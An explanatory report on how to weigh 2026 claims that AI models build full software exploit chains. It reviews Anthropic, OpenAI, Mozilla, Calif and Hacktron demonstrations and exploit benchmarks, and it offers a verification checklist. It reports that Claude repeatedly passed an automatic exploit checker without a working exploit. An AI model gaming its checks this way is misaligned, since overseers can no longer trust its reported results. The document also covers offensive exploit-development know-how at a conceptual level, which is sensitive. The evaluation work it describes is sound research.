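# Signs that would settle whether AI can build full exploit chains

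## What a full exploit chain is and what would count as evidence

A full exploit chain is a working sequence of exploits that crosses every security boundary between an attacker's starting point and their goal. The starting point might be a web page that the victim opens, and the goal might be control of the victim's computer. Modern browsers and operating systems have several barriers, so an attacker usually has to combine several software flaws to get through. In 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had begun to build these chains, or parts of them. The reports differ in what the model attacked and how much people helped.

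### The basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its makers meant to prevent. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, and a model can improve at one much faster than at the other. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the model as a major advance in exploit development. Its advance in finding vulnerabilities is harder to judge, partly because companies were spending far more on finding them at the same time.

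Attackers usually build a full exploit from exploit primitives, which are limited powers gained from a bug, such as reading or writing memory. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test of AI models on known flaws in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome), divides this process into 16 measurable capabilities. The lowest is reaching the faulty code. Causing a crash comes soon after, followed by various powers over memory. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes inside the attacked program. Causing a crash is still far from that. In May 2026, the publicly available models in *ExploitBench* could routinely trigger crashes, but only GPT-5.5 got past V8's internal sandbox and took control of the program's flow, and it did so on only one of 41 bugs.

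A sandbox is a restricted environment that confines a program, so that taking over the program does not give control of the machine. It is often combined with privilege separation, which means splitting software into parts with different powers. The part that handles untrusted material can do little by itself and must go through a more trusted part for anything sensitive. Sandboxes vary in size. V8 has one inside the engine, while a browser confines the whole process that displays a page in a much larger one. A headline about a model that "escaped the sandbox" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which sandbox it means.

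A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone finds or exploits before the vendor has a fix for it. Some writers use the word more narrowly, including Tarre (2026), whose *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* defines it as a flaw that attackers exploit before the patch comes out. The difference matters when a developer announces that its model "found zero-days", because attackers may never have exploited them. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public or patched but remains on systems whose owners have not installed the update. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis from IAPS, explains that attackers can begin exploiting a flaw once the patch is out and the details are public, while organisations using the software are still working out which of their machines need the patch. N-days also make an easier test. *ExploitBench* gives the model the patch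 at the start, which shows where the flaw is.

### One browser attack in outline

Suppose a Firefox user opens a hostile page. The browser handles the page in a sandboxed process reserved for that site. A flaw in the component that translates the page's scripts into machine code may let the attacker run code in that process. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the flaw gives the attacker control of only that process, which has few powers of its own.

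To go further, the attacker needs another flaw to break out into the parent process, the privileged part of the browser that the page's process depends on. Mozilla has published several flaws of this kind that AI models found. These bugs are real and serious, but each is only part of a chain, because the report assumes that the attacker has already taken over the page's process through a separate bug. The model was even allowed to alter Firefox's own code, as long as the altered code ran only inside the sandboxed process.

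The operating system adds its own defences, such as placing a program's memory at unpredictable addresses, and it distinguishes ordinary users from the administrator, or root. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two separate chains built by the company's GPT-6 Astra model. One escaped the browser's sandbox and executed commands on the host machine when the browser opened a file. The other took an unprivileged user to root on a hardened operating system. The browser chain is full if the stated goal is to run commands on the victim's machine, but it may stop one boundary short if the goal is root. OpenAI does not describe the two chains as a single attack.

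An exploit chain fails if any step fails, so one good defence can stop it. Mozilla had changed Firefox's design to block a type of sandbox escape that outside researchers kept reporting, and its logs later recorded AI models trying that route many times and failing. Bug counts are therefore weak evidence that AI can build full chains. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 bugs in Firefox 150 and rated 180 of them high severity. It bases that rating on predictable signs, such as the type of crash, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check. Mozilla also says that a single bug, even one of the highest severity, is usually not enough to compromise the browser.

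### Four claims that different evidence would settle

Someone who says that AI can build full exploit chains may mean any of the following.

1. Existence: a model has built a working full exploit chain at least once, with expert help.
2. Autonomy: a model has done so against a current, fully defended target, and no human did any of the exploit work.
3. Reliability: a model does so again and again, across targets, at a rate that someone has measured.
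4. Use: attackers use chains that AI built.

One verified case would show that AI can build full exploit chains, provided the chain reached its goal and crossed every security boundary in its way. In March 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a Firefox bug into a working exploit but was not yet writing full-chain exploits. The exploit worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of a modern browser's security features.

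Autonomy adds a condition about the target and a condition about the people, and a test can fail to meet either without anyone noticing at first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra produced a working browser chain after 29 hours. Only afterwards, OpenAI's experts established that the build it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the released product. Astra then took another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official stable release. If the test had ended at hour 29, it would have supported the claim of existence but left the claim of autonomy open.

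The amount of human help varies. According to the system card, in most AI-assisted research a person points the model at a part of the software, supplies ideas and steers it away from dead ends. OpenAI's experts could not do any of this in the Astra tests. They set the goal, provided source code and standard tools, supervised for safety and checked the results, but people also noticed the missing defences and asked for a second attempt. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 involved more help, since its prompts included varied hints about which code to examine.

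Judging reliability requires knowing the number of attempts, which reports of success tend to omit. Ben Asher and colleagues do include it, reporting that Opus 4.6 produced an exploit in two cases after hundreds of attempts on dozens of bugs. For Astra, the best figures come from Irregular, an outside testing company whose results appear in the same system card. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's own success against a stable browser release. Both can be true, but outsiders cannot tell how similar the targets were because OpenAI withholds the product names and configurations. For now, the evidence for autonomy is one developer's account of a few tests, and the evidence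 for reliability is weaker.

Laboratory results cannot settle whether attackers use AI to build full exploit chains. Even a failure in the laboratory does not rule it out, because skilled attackers may supply whatever the model lacks. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says it has for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. This is evidence that an attacker used AI to develop an exploit, but Google's announcement does not describe a chain.

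### The indicators on offer

Developers, researchers and forecasters have proposed many signs to watch, but few bear directly on a full chain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards it requires, includes two signs, the capability levels High and Critical. A model counts as High if it can build zero-day exploits that work remotely on systems with strong defences, or if it gives real help with intrusions that are complex and hard to detect, so it could qualify by assisting an intrusion that involves no new exploit. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only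 a high-level goal. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at High, and in September 2026 it made Astra the first model it has designated Critical. The word "many" brings Critical close to a claim of reliability, though OpenAI gives no number for it.

Researchers mostly measure parts of the work. *ExploitBench* covers the steps up to running code inside the JavaScript engine, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can escape the browser's outer sandbox. Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen benchmarks and can show whether a model is ahead of the trend, but not whether a particular chain works. The security researcher Heelan tested repeatability more directly in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He gave agents running on two models a zero-day in QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter, and varied the defences and the objective across six scenarios.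 The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. Heelan published the code so that others can repeat the experiment. However, QuickJS is a much smaller target than a browser and has no separate sandboxed process to escape.

Some government tests use "attack chain" in another sense, to mean a series of steps that takes a model across a simulated network of several machines. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on these multi-step simulations. They require difficult planning, but a model can do well on them without ever defeating the layered defences of one modern browser.

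Hacking contests come closer to testing full exploit chains. Pwn2Own, which the Zero Day Initiative runs, requires every entry to be a separate and unique exploit chain. But the entrants are people, and according to Trend Micro, the security company behind the Zero Day Initiative, every team at the Berlin event in May 2026 used a language model somewhere in its work, so it is unclear how much of any winning chain a model built.

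Evidence about attackers' behaviour is indirect. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on threat intelligence, ranks model providers' logs as the clearest source, but they have a large gap because they don't cover anyone running an open model on private hardware. Anthropic has published this type of analysis for misuse of its generally available models. Another measure is time to exploit, the number of days from a patch or public disclosure to the first known exploitation. It has been falling, but the consultancy ControlPlane notes that the fall began before language models were widely used. Google also publishes an annual count of zero-days exploited by attackers, which was 90 for 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). It includes these vulnerabilities regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the exploits.

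Forecasters have so far favoured questions that are easy to resolve. One example on the prediction market Manifold is *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability*, which has a deadline at the end of 2026 and has stood at 90%. It resolves yes if a CVE report, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, credits an AI agent with the discovery. A yes would establish that AI can find a bug in a real system, but it would leave all four claims open.

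| Indicator | Who proposed or publishes it | What it observes | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit in a weakened test environment | Ben Asher and colleagues | Whether a model can exploit a browser-engine bug with some defences removed | Existence, as an early sign |
| High threshold | OpenAI | Zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or help with complex intrusions | Existence, in part |
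| Critical threshold | OpenAI | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems without human intervention, or novel end-to-end attacks | Autonomy; reliability in part |
| Supervised attack on a real product | OpenAI | Whether a model completes a chain while experts contribute no ideas | Existence and autonomy |
| Capability ladder | *ExploitBench* | Progress from a known V8 bug towards code execution | Reliability, for one link |
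| Combined cyber index | Epoch AI | Performance across about fifteen benchmarks, compared with the trend | None directly |
| Repeated exploit writing under varied defences | Heelan | How many scenarios a model solves on one small target | Reliability, for one link |
| Simulated network attacks | AI Security Institute | Progress through a multi-step attack on an imitation network | None directly |
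| Contest entries | No named proposer; Zero Day Initiative runs the contest | Working chains from human teams that use AI | Existence, if the team documents the model's part |
| Time to exploit | ControlPlane | Speed of exploitation after disclosure | Use, weakly |
| Yearly count of exploited zero-days | Charrier and colleagues | Known zero-day exploitation in real attacks | Use, weakly |
| Forensic attribution | Google; *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* | Traces of AI in an attacker's exploit, malware or logs | Use |
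| Model providers' records | Anthropic; *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* | What attackers ask a hosted model to do | Use |
| Criminal forums and markets | *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* | Which AI tools criminals trade and discuss | Use, weakly |
| Credit for a new vulnerability | Manifold | Whether a CVE report names an AI agent as discoverer | None; it concerns finding bugs |

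A leading indicator changes before the event it helps to predict, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards and confirms it. In March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues presented their exploit as a leading indicator, calling it "an important early warning sign". A month later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which chained several vulnerabilities and wrote a browser exploit, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Counts of real attacks are lagging indicators. Google published its total for 2025 in March 2026, and Tarre reports Google's caution that the figure may still change as past incidents come to light. Whether an indicator leads or lags also depends on the claim being tested. A chain built in a developer's laboratory confirms after the fact that AI can build one, but it is an early sign of attackers using AI to do so, because they may not yet have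 a model as capable.

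## Checking demonstrations announced by AI developers and researchers

Nearly all the evidence that AI can build full exploit chains comes from people describing their own work. In March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that Claude was not yet writing full-chain exploits. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer Anthropic model had chained four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that escaped two layers of sandbox. Anthropic announced this exploit without publishing it. Readers need the same few facts about every demonstration to judge such claims.

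### A checklist for an announced chain

The first things to check in a demonstration are its starting point and goal, because the definition of a full exploit chain depends on both. Someone who picks the goal after seeing the result can make almost any chain look complete. The reader can then ask about seven other things.

1. Target version: which release did the model attack, and was it current at the time? An outdated release is an easier target, because it still contains n-days.
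2. Defences: which protections were switched on? If the testers removed a sandbox, their result is no evidence about that sandbox.
3. Bugs: how many did the chain use, and had anyone published them before? When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on known flaws in the Linux kernel, the model sometimes referred to exploitation guides that other people had written.
4. Human input: who chose the bugs, supplied ideas, restarted the model when it got stuck and joined the pieces together?
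5. Full logs: how many attempts failed, and what happened in the ones that succeeded?
6. Outside reproduction: has anyone independent of the developer run the exploit on a clean copy of the target?
7. Release of proof: has the developer published the exploit, or committed itself to publishing it once a fix is out?

The logs matter because a developer can make many attempts and announce only the one that worked. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 in 200 chance of success. After 350 attempts, roughly the number Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 in its March test, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^350, or about 83%. Without the logs, outsiders couldn't distinguish a model with that success rate from one that succeeds every time.

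Reviewers can also use logs to spot false successes. Ben Asher and colleagues used an automatic checker to decide whether Claude had produced a working exploit, and had to strengthen it several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass without one. They then took the finished exploit apart themselves to confirm it was real.

### Anthropic's four-bug browser chain

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's exploit escaped both the sandbox around the renderer, the process that displays a web page, and the operating system's sandbox. If that is accurate, the chain meets the definition for an attacker who starts with a web page and wants to run code outside the browser's confinement. They also describe a web page that lets an attacker write directly to the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part.

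They don't name the browsers or the versions, because the vendors had not yet fixed the bugs. Their statement that every exploit they discuss ran on a fully hardened system is too broad. In the same post, they mention Firefox exploits that ran in a test harness without the browser's process sandbox, and two Linux exploits that need a permission most hardened machines don't grant. Neither exception concerns the four-bug chain, but the general statement isn't enough to establish that the chain ran on a fully hardened system.

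The human role is harder to establish. Carlini and colleagues list a browser sandbox escape among the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote autonomously. But in their section on browsers, they write that the model found and combined the first exploit primitives without help, and that the researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". In one case, this joint work added a sandbox escape and a further step to the kernel. The two passages may describe different exploits. If they describe the same one, the chain supports the claim that such an exploit exists but is weak evidence that the model can build one autonomously.

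They don't give the number of attempts behind the browser chain either, although they give more detail about other work. For Linux, they gave the model a list of 100 known flaws, and it picked 40 as potentially exploitable. It then wrote working exploits in more than half of the attempts, each giving an ordinary user root access. They also report nearly a dozen Linux exploits that chain two, three or four bugs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability to combine primitives into complete attacks was part of what had concerned them most.

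The exploit that outsiders can examine most closely is a simpler one, for a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit, which gives anyone on the internet root on a machine running NFS, a file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues state that nobody helped after the initial request. The flaw has a public catalogue number, and an independent company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit it with human guidance. This is fairly good evidence that a model can write a serious exploit alone, but weak evidence about chains, because the defences that would normally stop such an attack did not apply to that part of FreeBSD.

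### What the hash commitments prove

When Anthropic published its results, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so it published hashes of 15 documents instead of the documents themselves. Two of the documents are labelled as exploit chains on web browsers.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anthropic used SHA-3-224, which produces 224 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a different one. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can run the function on it and compare the result with the string from April.

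Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, so attackers learn nothing from it. Nor can anyone in practice find two files with the same hash, because the best general method would take about 2^112 attempts. Anthropic therefore can't write a better exploit in July and pass it off as the one it had in April. A matching document proves that Anthropic had that exact file when it published the hash.

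A hash proves nothing about a file's contents until the file is released, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the file could be empty. Releasing it still leaves most of the checklist unanswered. Someone has to run the exploit to find out whether it works. A matching hash doesn't show whether a model wrote the file, how much people helped or how many attempts failed. A hash of the complete logs would be better evidence of autonomy, although a developer could edit the logs before hashing them.

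Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the vulnerability to the affected party. For anything it had reported by 7 April, that period ended by 20 August 2026. Some deadlines are later because Anthropic was still reporting some of the bugs when it published the post. On 17 July, all 15 hashes were still in place. It is unclear whether Anthropic has replaced any of them since then.

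Outsiders can't use the disclosure dashboard that Anthropic updated on 2 November to check the April hashes. The dashboard has its own ledger of 7,349 hashes and does not mention the April ones. The ledger uses SHA-3-512, a longer version of the hash function, so the two sets can't be matched. A few of its public entries resemble bugs that Carlini and colleagues described without naming the software, including one in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, and one in the cryptography library Botan. Even if these are the same bugs, checking the April hashes requires the original files. None of the CVE records on the dashboard describes a browser exploit chain.

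The ledger improves on the April list in some ways. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that each hash covers a document that includes the affected project, a description, steps to reproduce the bug and a fingerprint of the file that demonstrates it. Anthropic never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding, so outsiders can count the hashes whose documents it never publishes. However, the document has no field for human help. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so an archived copy of the page is better evidence of the date.

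Outsiders have already used the ledger to check whether Anthropic is keeping its disclosure commitments. In June 2026, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that the ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw and showed only 27 fixed findings, and that ten undisclosed findings had passed the 90-day mark. It also identified conflicting terms in Anthropic's disclosure policy, which calls for publication after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, but elsewhere calls for a wait of 45 days after the patch. The policy also allows extensions. By November, the ledger included the FreeBSD flaw, and Anthropic counted 629 patched vulnerabilities among the 5,087 it had reported. If the finding behind a hash is still undisclosed after its due date, that is therefore a reason to ask Anthropic for an explanation, but weak evidence that the exploit never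 existed.

### Mozilla's account of the Firefox work

Mozilla makes the software under attack, so it can confirm a bug with more authority than the model's developer can. Mozilla normally keeps detailed security reports private for several months after releasing a fix, but in this case it made 12 public early. It chose them from different parts of Firefox by a process it calls "somewhat arbitrary". Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

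Mozilla's engineers also shaped the search by building their own scaffold, watching its early runs and adjusting the prompts. They still use human judgement, along with automated signals, to decide which parts of the code the models examine.

Mozilla's account is better evidence than Anthropic's post on most of the checklist. It names the target, the vendor has confirmed the bugs, and outsiders can read some of the reports. But it covers separate bugs, and one of the sandbox escapes would work only with a second, hypothetical flaw. Mozilla therefore confirms that AI can find the components of a chain in a modern browser. It does not report a complete chain against Firefox, so it does not confirm Anthropic's account.

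### Calif's five-bug Chrome chain

Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* shows more of the human work. The security firm describes a chain of five bugs in Google Chrome, three in the renderer's part of the attack and two in the GPU process, which handles graphics. A team of three worked on the chain part-time for about three months, using Gemini, Claude and Codex. They found the first bug in March 2026 and had a reliable exploit by the first week of June.

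The team names the exact versions of Windows and of Chrome's V8 engine. It has also released demonstration code that others can run in V8's developer shell, a small program that contains the engine without the rest of the browser. Google's bug bounty programme paid the team US$117,000 in total, which is some vendor confirmation that the bugs were real.

Calif says explicitly that people led the work. The researchers chose what information to give the models, asked for a shortlist of bugs and debated the candidates. Claude and Codex did most of the tedious tuning that made the exploit reliable, and the researchers then tested whether it was as reliable as the models claimed. Claude also suggested a mathematical result that solved a problem the team was stuck on.

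The team left Claude alone to move the exploit from the developer shell into the real browser. Claude tried many strategies and failed, then succeeded immediately after a researcher gave it a four-word hint. A summary that counted only hours of human work would not show how much this help mattered, since the hint took almost no time. Claude's initial failure is also a reason for caution about tests that end inside the engine, as *ExploitBench* does.

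Calif estimates that a top firm would once have needed six months to a year of full-time work to get the same result. It based this on experience and had no comparison team. However, the researcher who found all the bugs had almost no background in browser research, which suggests that AI can replace some specialist knowledge.

Whether reaching the GPU process makes this a full exploit chain depends on the goal. Calif calls it one and argues that a full chain can end anywhere between the renderer and the kernel, depending on its purpose. The chain is full if the goal is to run code in the GPU process, but most people who ask whether AI can build full chains have control of the victim's computer in mind. By that standard the chain is incomplete, because Calif crossed several real boundaries but not the last one. The GPU process has more privileges than the renderer but is still restricted,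 so an attacker would also need to break into the main browser process or the kernel.

### Hacktron's two-bug chain

Soon after the Mythos Preview announcement, a researcher at the security firm Hacktron asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the copy of Chrome inside the chat application Discord. Many desktop applications contain their own copy of the browser and update it late. Discord's copy was version 138, nine major versions behind, and its main window had no sandbox, so the exploit chain needed only two bugs. According to Hacktron, an application with the sandbox enabled would need a third.

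Both bugs were already public. Claude built the first part of the exploit from the code change that fixed one of them, without a published exploit to copy. The second part used a bypass of V8's internal sandbox that another researcher had reported. The finished chain opened the calculator, a common way to show that an exploit can run commands on a machine.

Hacktron reports its failures and the resources it used in unusual detail. The work took a week, 2.3 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and $2,283 in fees. Over 22 sessions, 27 of Claude's approaches failed. The researcher spent about 20 hours ending hopeless sessions and redirecting the model, and describes this role as purely operational. But the researcher also stopped letting Claude choose the first bug after too many wasted sessions, and picked the second bug. Choosing a promising bug is a large part of exploit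 work, so the researcher contributed more than this description suggests.

The technical write-up also lists its target as Chrome for Testing 138, a developer build, rather than Discord itself. An attack on a Discord user would also need a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit, and Hacktron did not supply one. Claude wrote the technical explanation, which contradicts itself about one of the exploit's checks. An exploit can work even when the model's explanation of it is wrong, so reading the explanation can't replace running the exploit.

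If an attacker can already run a script in Discord's main window, two bugs cross every remaining boundary to running commands on the machine, so this counts as a full exploit chain. It was built with expert help against an outdated and weakly defended target. It is some evidence that AI can build a full chain in at least one case, but not that it can do so against current browsers with all their defences on.

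### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level in September 2026. A model can reach that level either by building zero-day exploits unaided across many hardened systems or by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Astra's browser chain and its separate chain to root fit the second route better. They are some evidence that the model can work from a goal, because OpenAI's experts contributed no ideas for the attack. But two successes on unnamed products can't establish that a model can attack "many" systems.

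OpenAI's own experts checked the results and found that the first build lacked some of the browser's defences. If they had missed this, OpenAI could have announced a chain against a weakened browser as a chain against the real one. Irregular's outside tests are useful evidence about Astra's general ability, but they did not reproduce either chain.

The designation has some value as a signal beyond the published tests. OpenAI has seen configurations and results that it withholds from everyone else, and its framework ties the Critical level to stricter safeguards, so applying the label burdens the company. But the label also advertises a powerful model, and a cautious company may apply it before the evidence is complete. The designation shows that OpenAI takes its results seriously, but it rests on the same tests, so it is not independent evidence.

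| Check | Carlini and colleagues: Mythos Preview chain | Mozilla: Firefox bugs | Calif: Chrome chain | Hacktron: Discord chain | OpenAI: Astra browser chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target version | Unnamed | Firefox, with most fixes in version 150 | Exact Windows and V8 versions | Chrome 138, long outdated | Official stable release, unnamed |
| Defences | All on, according to Anthropic | Escapes start inside a compromised process | Chain stops at the restricted GPU process | No sandbox on Discord's main window | Some missing at first, then those of the stable release |
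| Bugs | Four, unpublished | 271 separate bugs, no chain | Five, newly found | Two, both public | More than one |
| Human input | Unclear; researchers joined in on at least one chain | Engineers built the scaffold and guided the search | Three part-time researchers led | About 20 hours, including the choice of bugs | Goal, source code, tools and a request for a second attempt |
| Logs | No attempt count for this chain | Twelve bug reports | Timeline and examples of help | Failed approaches, sessions and cost | Hours worked |
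| Outside check | None reported | The vendor confirmed the bugs | Google paid bounties | None reported | OpenAI's experts; Irregular ran different tests |
| Proof | Hashes, unopened on 17 July | Public bug reports | Demonstration code | Technical write-up | Product and configuration withheld |

### The sceptics' case and the replies

Sceptics point out that developers choose which successes to announce and profit from the attention. Protos' *Secret Claude model ‘better than all but the most skilled humans’* notes that Anthropic has an incentive to praise an unreleased model to attract media coverage and funding, and that it withheld the details of most of the bugs. The two exceptions Protos names, in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, don't involve exploit chains. The OpenBSD bug lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, and Anthropic itself thinks the FFmpeg bug would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

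Some of Anthropic's claims are little more than anecdotes. Carlini and colleagues write that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to produce an exploit overnight and had a complete one the next morning. They don't say what software it attacked, which defences were on or how many similar attempts failed. The story may well be true, but it fails almost every item on the checklist.

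Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models, and concludes that the size of the advance is unclear. This casts doubt on whether Mythos Preview is special, but not much on whether AI can do this work, since it implies that more models can do some of it. Aisle could also replicate only what Anthropic had published, which did not include the browser chain, and a bug is easier to find once someone has announced where it is.

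Reporting only selected successes does not undermine the claim that AI can build a full exploit chain, since one genuine chain is enough to prove it. A sceptic of that claim has to argue that the chain is incomplete or did not work. Selection is a much more serious problem for claims about how reliably AI can build such chains.

Developers do report some failures. Mythos Preview found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. It also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor. OpenAI published Irregular's unfavourable results. Reporting these failures makes the developers' accounts more credible, though the developers also chose which failures to report.

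Another reply is that Calif and Hacktron don't sell the models they used. Both are security firms with their own interests, and Calif collected bounties, but neither needed to make a particular model look good. Both made substantial progress with models less capable than Mythos Preview or, in Calif's case, with a mixture of tools and a lot of human direction. That makes Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims more plausible. But the two firms can't confirm that a stronger model no longer needs human direction, and the evidence for that still comes from the developers.

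Developers could let others check much of a demonstration without endangering anyone. Before the test, they could agree with an outside tester on the target and the number of attempts. They could publish a hash of the complete logs on the day the test ends, then release the logs and the exploit after the vendor's fix has reached users.

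## Reading exploit-development benchmarks

Benchmarks are the best available evidence on reliability because their tasks are set in advance and failures are counted, whereas developers can choose which demonstrations to announce. Most of the commonly cited figures come from three tests: *ExploitBench*, *ExploitGym* and Anthropic's test on Firefox 147. In each, the model receives a known bug and must write an exploit for it, but the test ends before a browser chain is complete.

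### ExploitBench: up to control of one tab

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built *ExploitBench* from 41 patched bugs in V8. For each bug, the model receives the vulnerable source code, the patch and standard debugging tools, but no working exploit to copy. The benchmark defines 16 capabilities in five tiers, and the model tries to demonstrate as many as it can. The last two columns below show the number of bugs on which each model reached a tier unaided.

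| Tier | Capabilities | What the model can do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Reach the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | 3 | Trigger the bug | 37 | 27 |
| 3 | 4 | Control memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | Locate or control memory outside that sandbox | 21 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | Redirect the program, then run its own code | 18 | 1 |

A program does all the checking. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program hides a new random value there and compares the exploit's answer with it. The exploit must pass three rounds, with memory arranged differently each time, so an answer copied from an earlier run fails.

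Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose a turn limit because a spending limit would penalise expensive models and a time limit would penalise slow ones. Each model gets three attempts per bug and needs to succeed only once.

Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs, counting every bug on which at least one of six attempts across two versions of the test worked. The model succeeded on 18 bugs when it worked unaided and on 16 when the test software sent it reminders, such as to keep going or to submit what it had. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* incorrectly calls these automated reminders human hints.

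Accounts differ on who ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators to verify. Lee and Brumley write that they ran every experiment themselves and that Anthropic only supplied credits. They have published the transcripts for the public models, which don't include Mythos Preview. A fake exploit is unlikely to have passed the automatic checks, but outsiders can't confirm how many attempts there were.

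Code execution in this test means escaping V8's own sandbox and controlling the process V8 runs in, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over an entire browser tab. An attacker would still have to escape the browser's process sandbox and, if the goal is root, get past the operating system's controls. The test also runs V8 outside a browser, and Calif found that moving an exploit from V8's developer shell into real Chrome was a separate obstacle.

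### ExploitGym: many targets, with the defences off

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers much more software but scores only success or failure. Of its 898 tasks, 520 use bugs in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets a description of the bug, an input that triggers it and one two-hour attempt. To succeed, it must run code with privileges it shouldn't have and use them to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. In the baseline test, the standard defences are off.

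Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but Wang and colleagues count only 157 as successes because an exploit must use the bug that the task supplied. An AI judge reads the log to check this. In the other 69 cases, the model got in another way. Models that did this had usually found a more useful flaw near the supplied bug. More rarely, they had classified the supplied bug as unexploitable and searched for others. GPT-5.5 captured flags without using the supplied bug even more often, with 210 flags and 120 successes.

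The 157 better measures whether a model can exploit a particular bug, which defenders need to know when deciding how urgently to patch. The 226 is more relevant to attackers, who don't care which bug works. But the other 69 aren't necessarily discoveries, because older software contains flaws that a model may have read about, and the judge also rejects exploits that reproduce a public one.

The figure of 157 may be slightly too high. Two AI judges scored most models' runs, but only Claude Code scored those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 runs, Claude Code made two mistakes, both times by accepting an exploit for the wrong bug. Mythos Preview also received an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues say all the models had identical prompts.

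The defences make a much bigger difference. Wang and colleagues took the tasks each model had solved and reran them with standard defences on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. In V8, where the added defences were its internal sandbox and unpredictable memory addresses, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 38 to 17. Quoting 157 as the number of real systems Mythos Preview can break into therefore overstates it more than threefold.

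Even with those defences on, the V8 tasks use the engine's shell and leave out the same boundaries as *ExploitBench*. In the kernel tasks, which start later in the chain, the model already runs code in a restricted process and has to break out by taking over the kernel. *ExploitGym* therefore tests something like the first and last links of a browser chain, but no task requires a model to join them. The restricted process in the kernel tasks isn't a browser process, so success there doesn't show that the same exploit would work from inside a web page.

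### The Firefox 147 test

The most dramatic comparison comes from Anthropic's own test. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of a full exploit.

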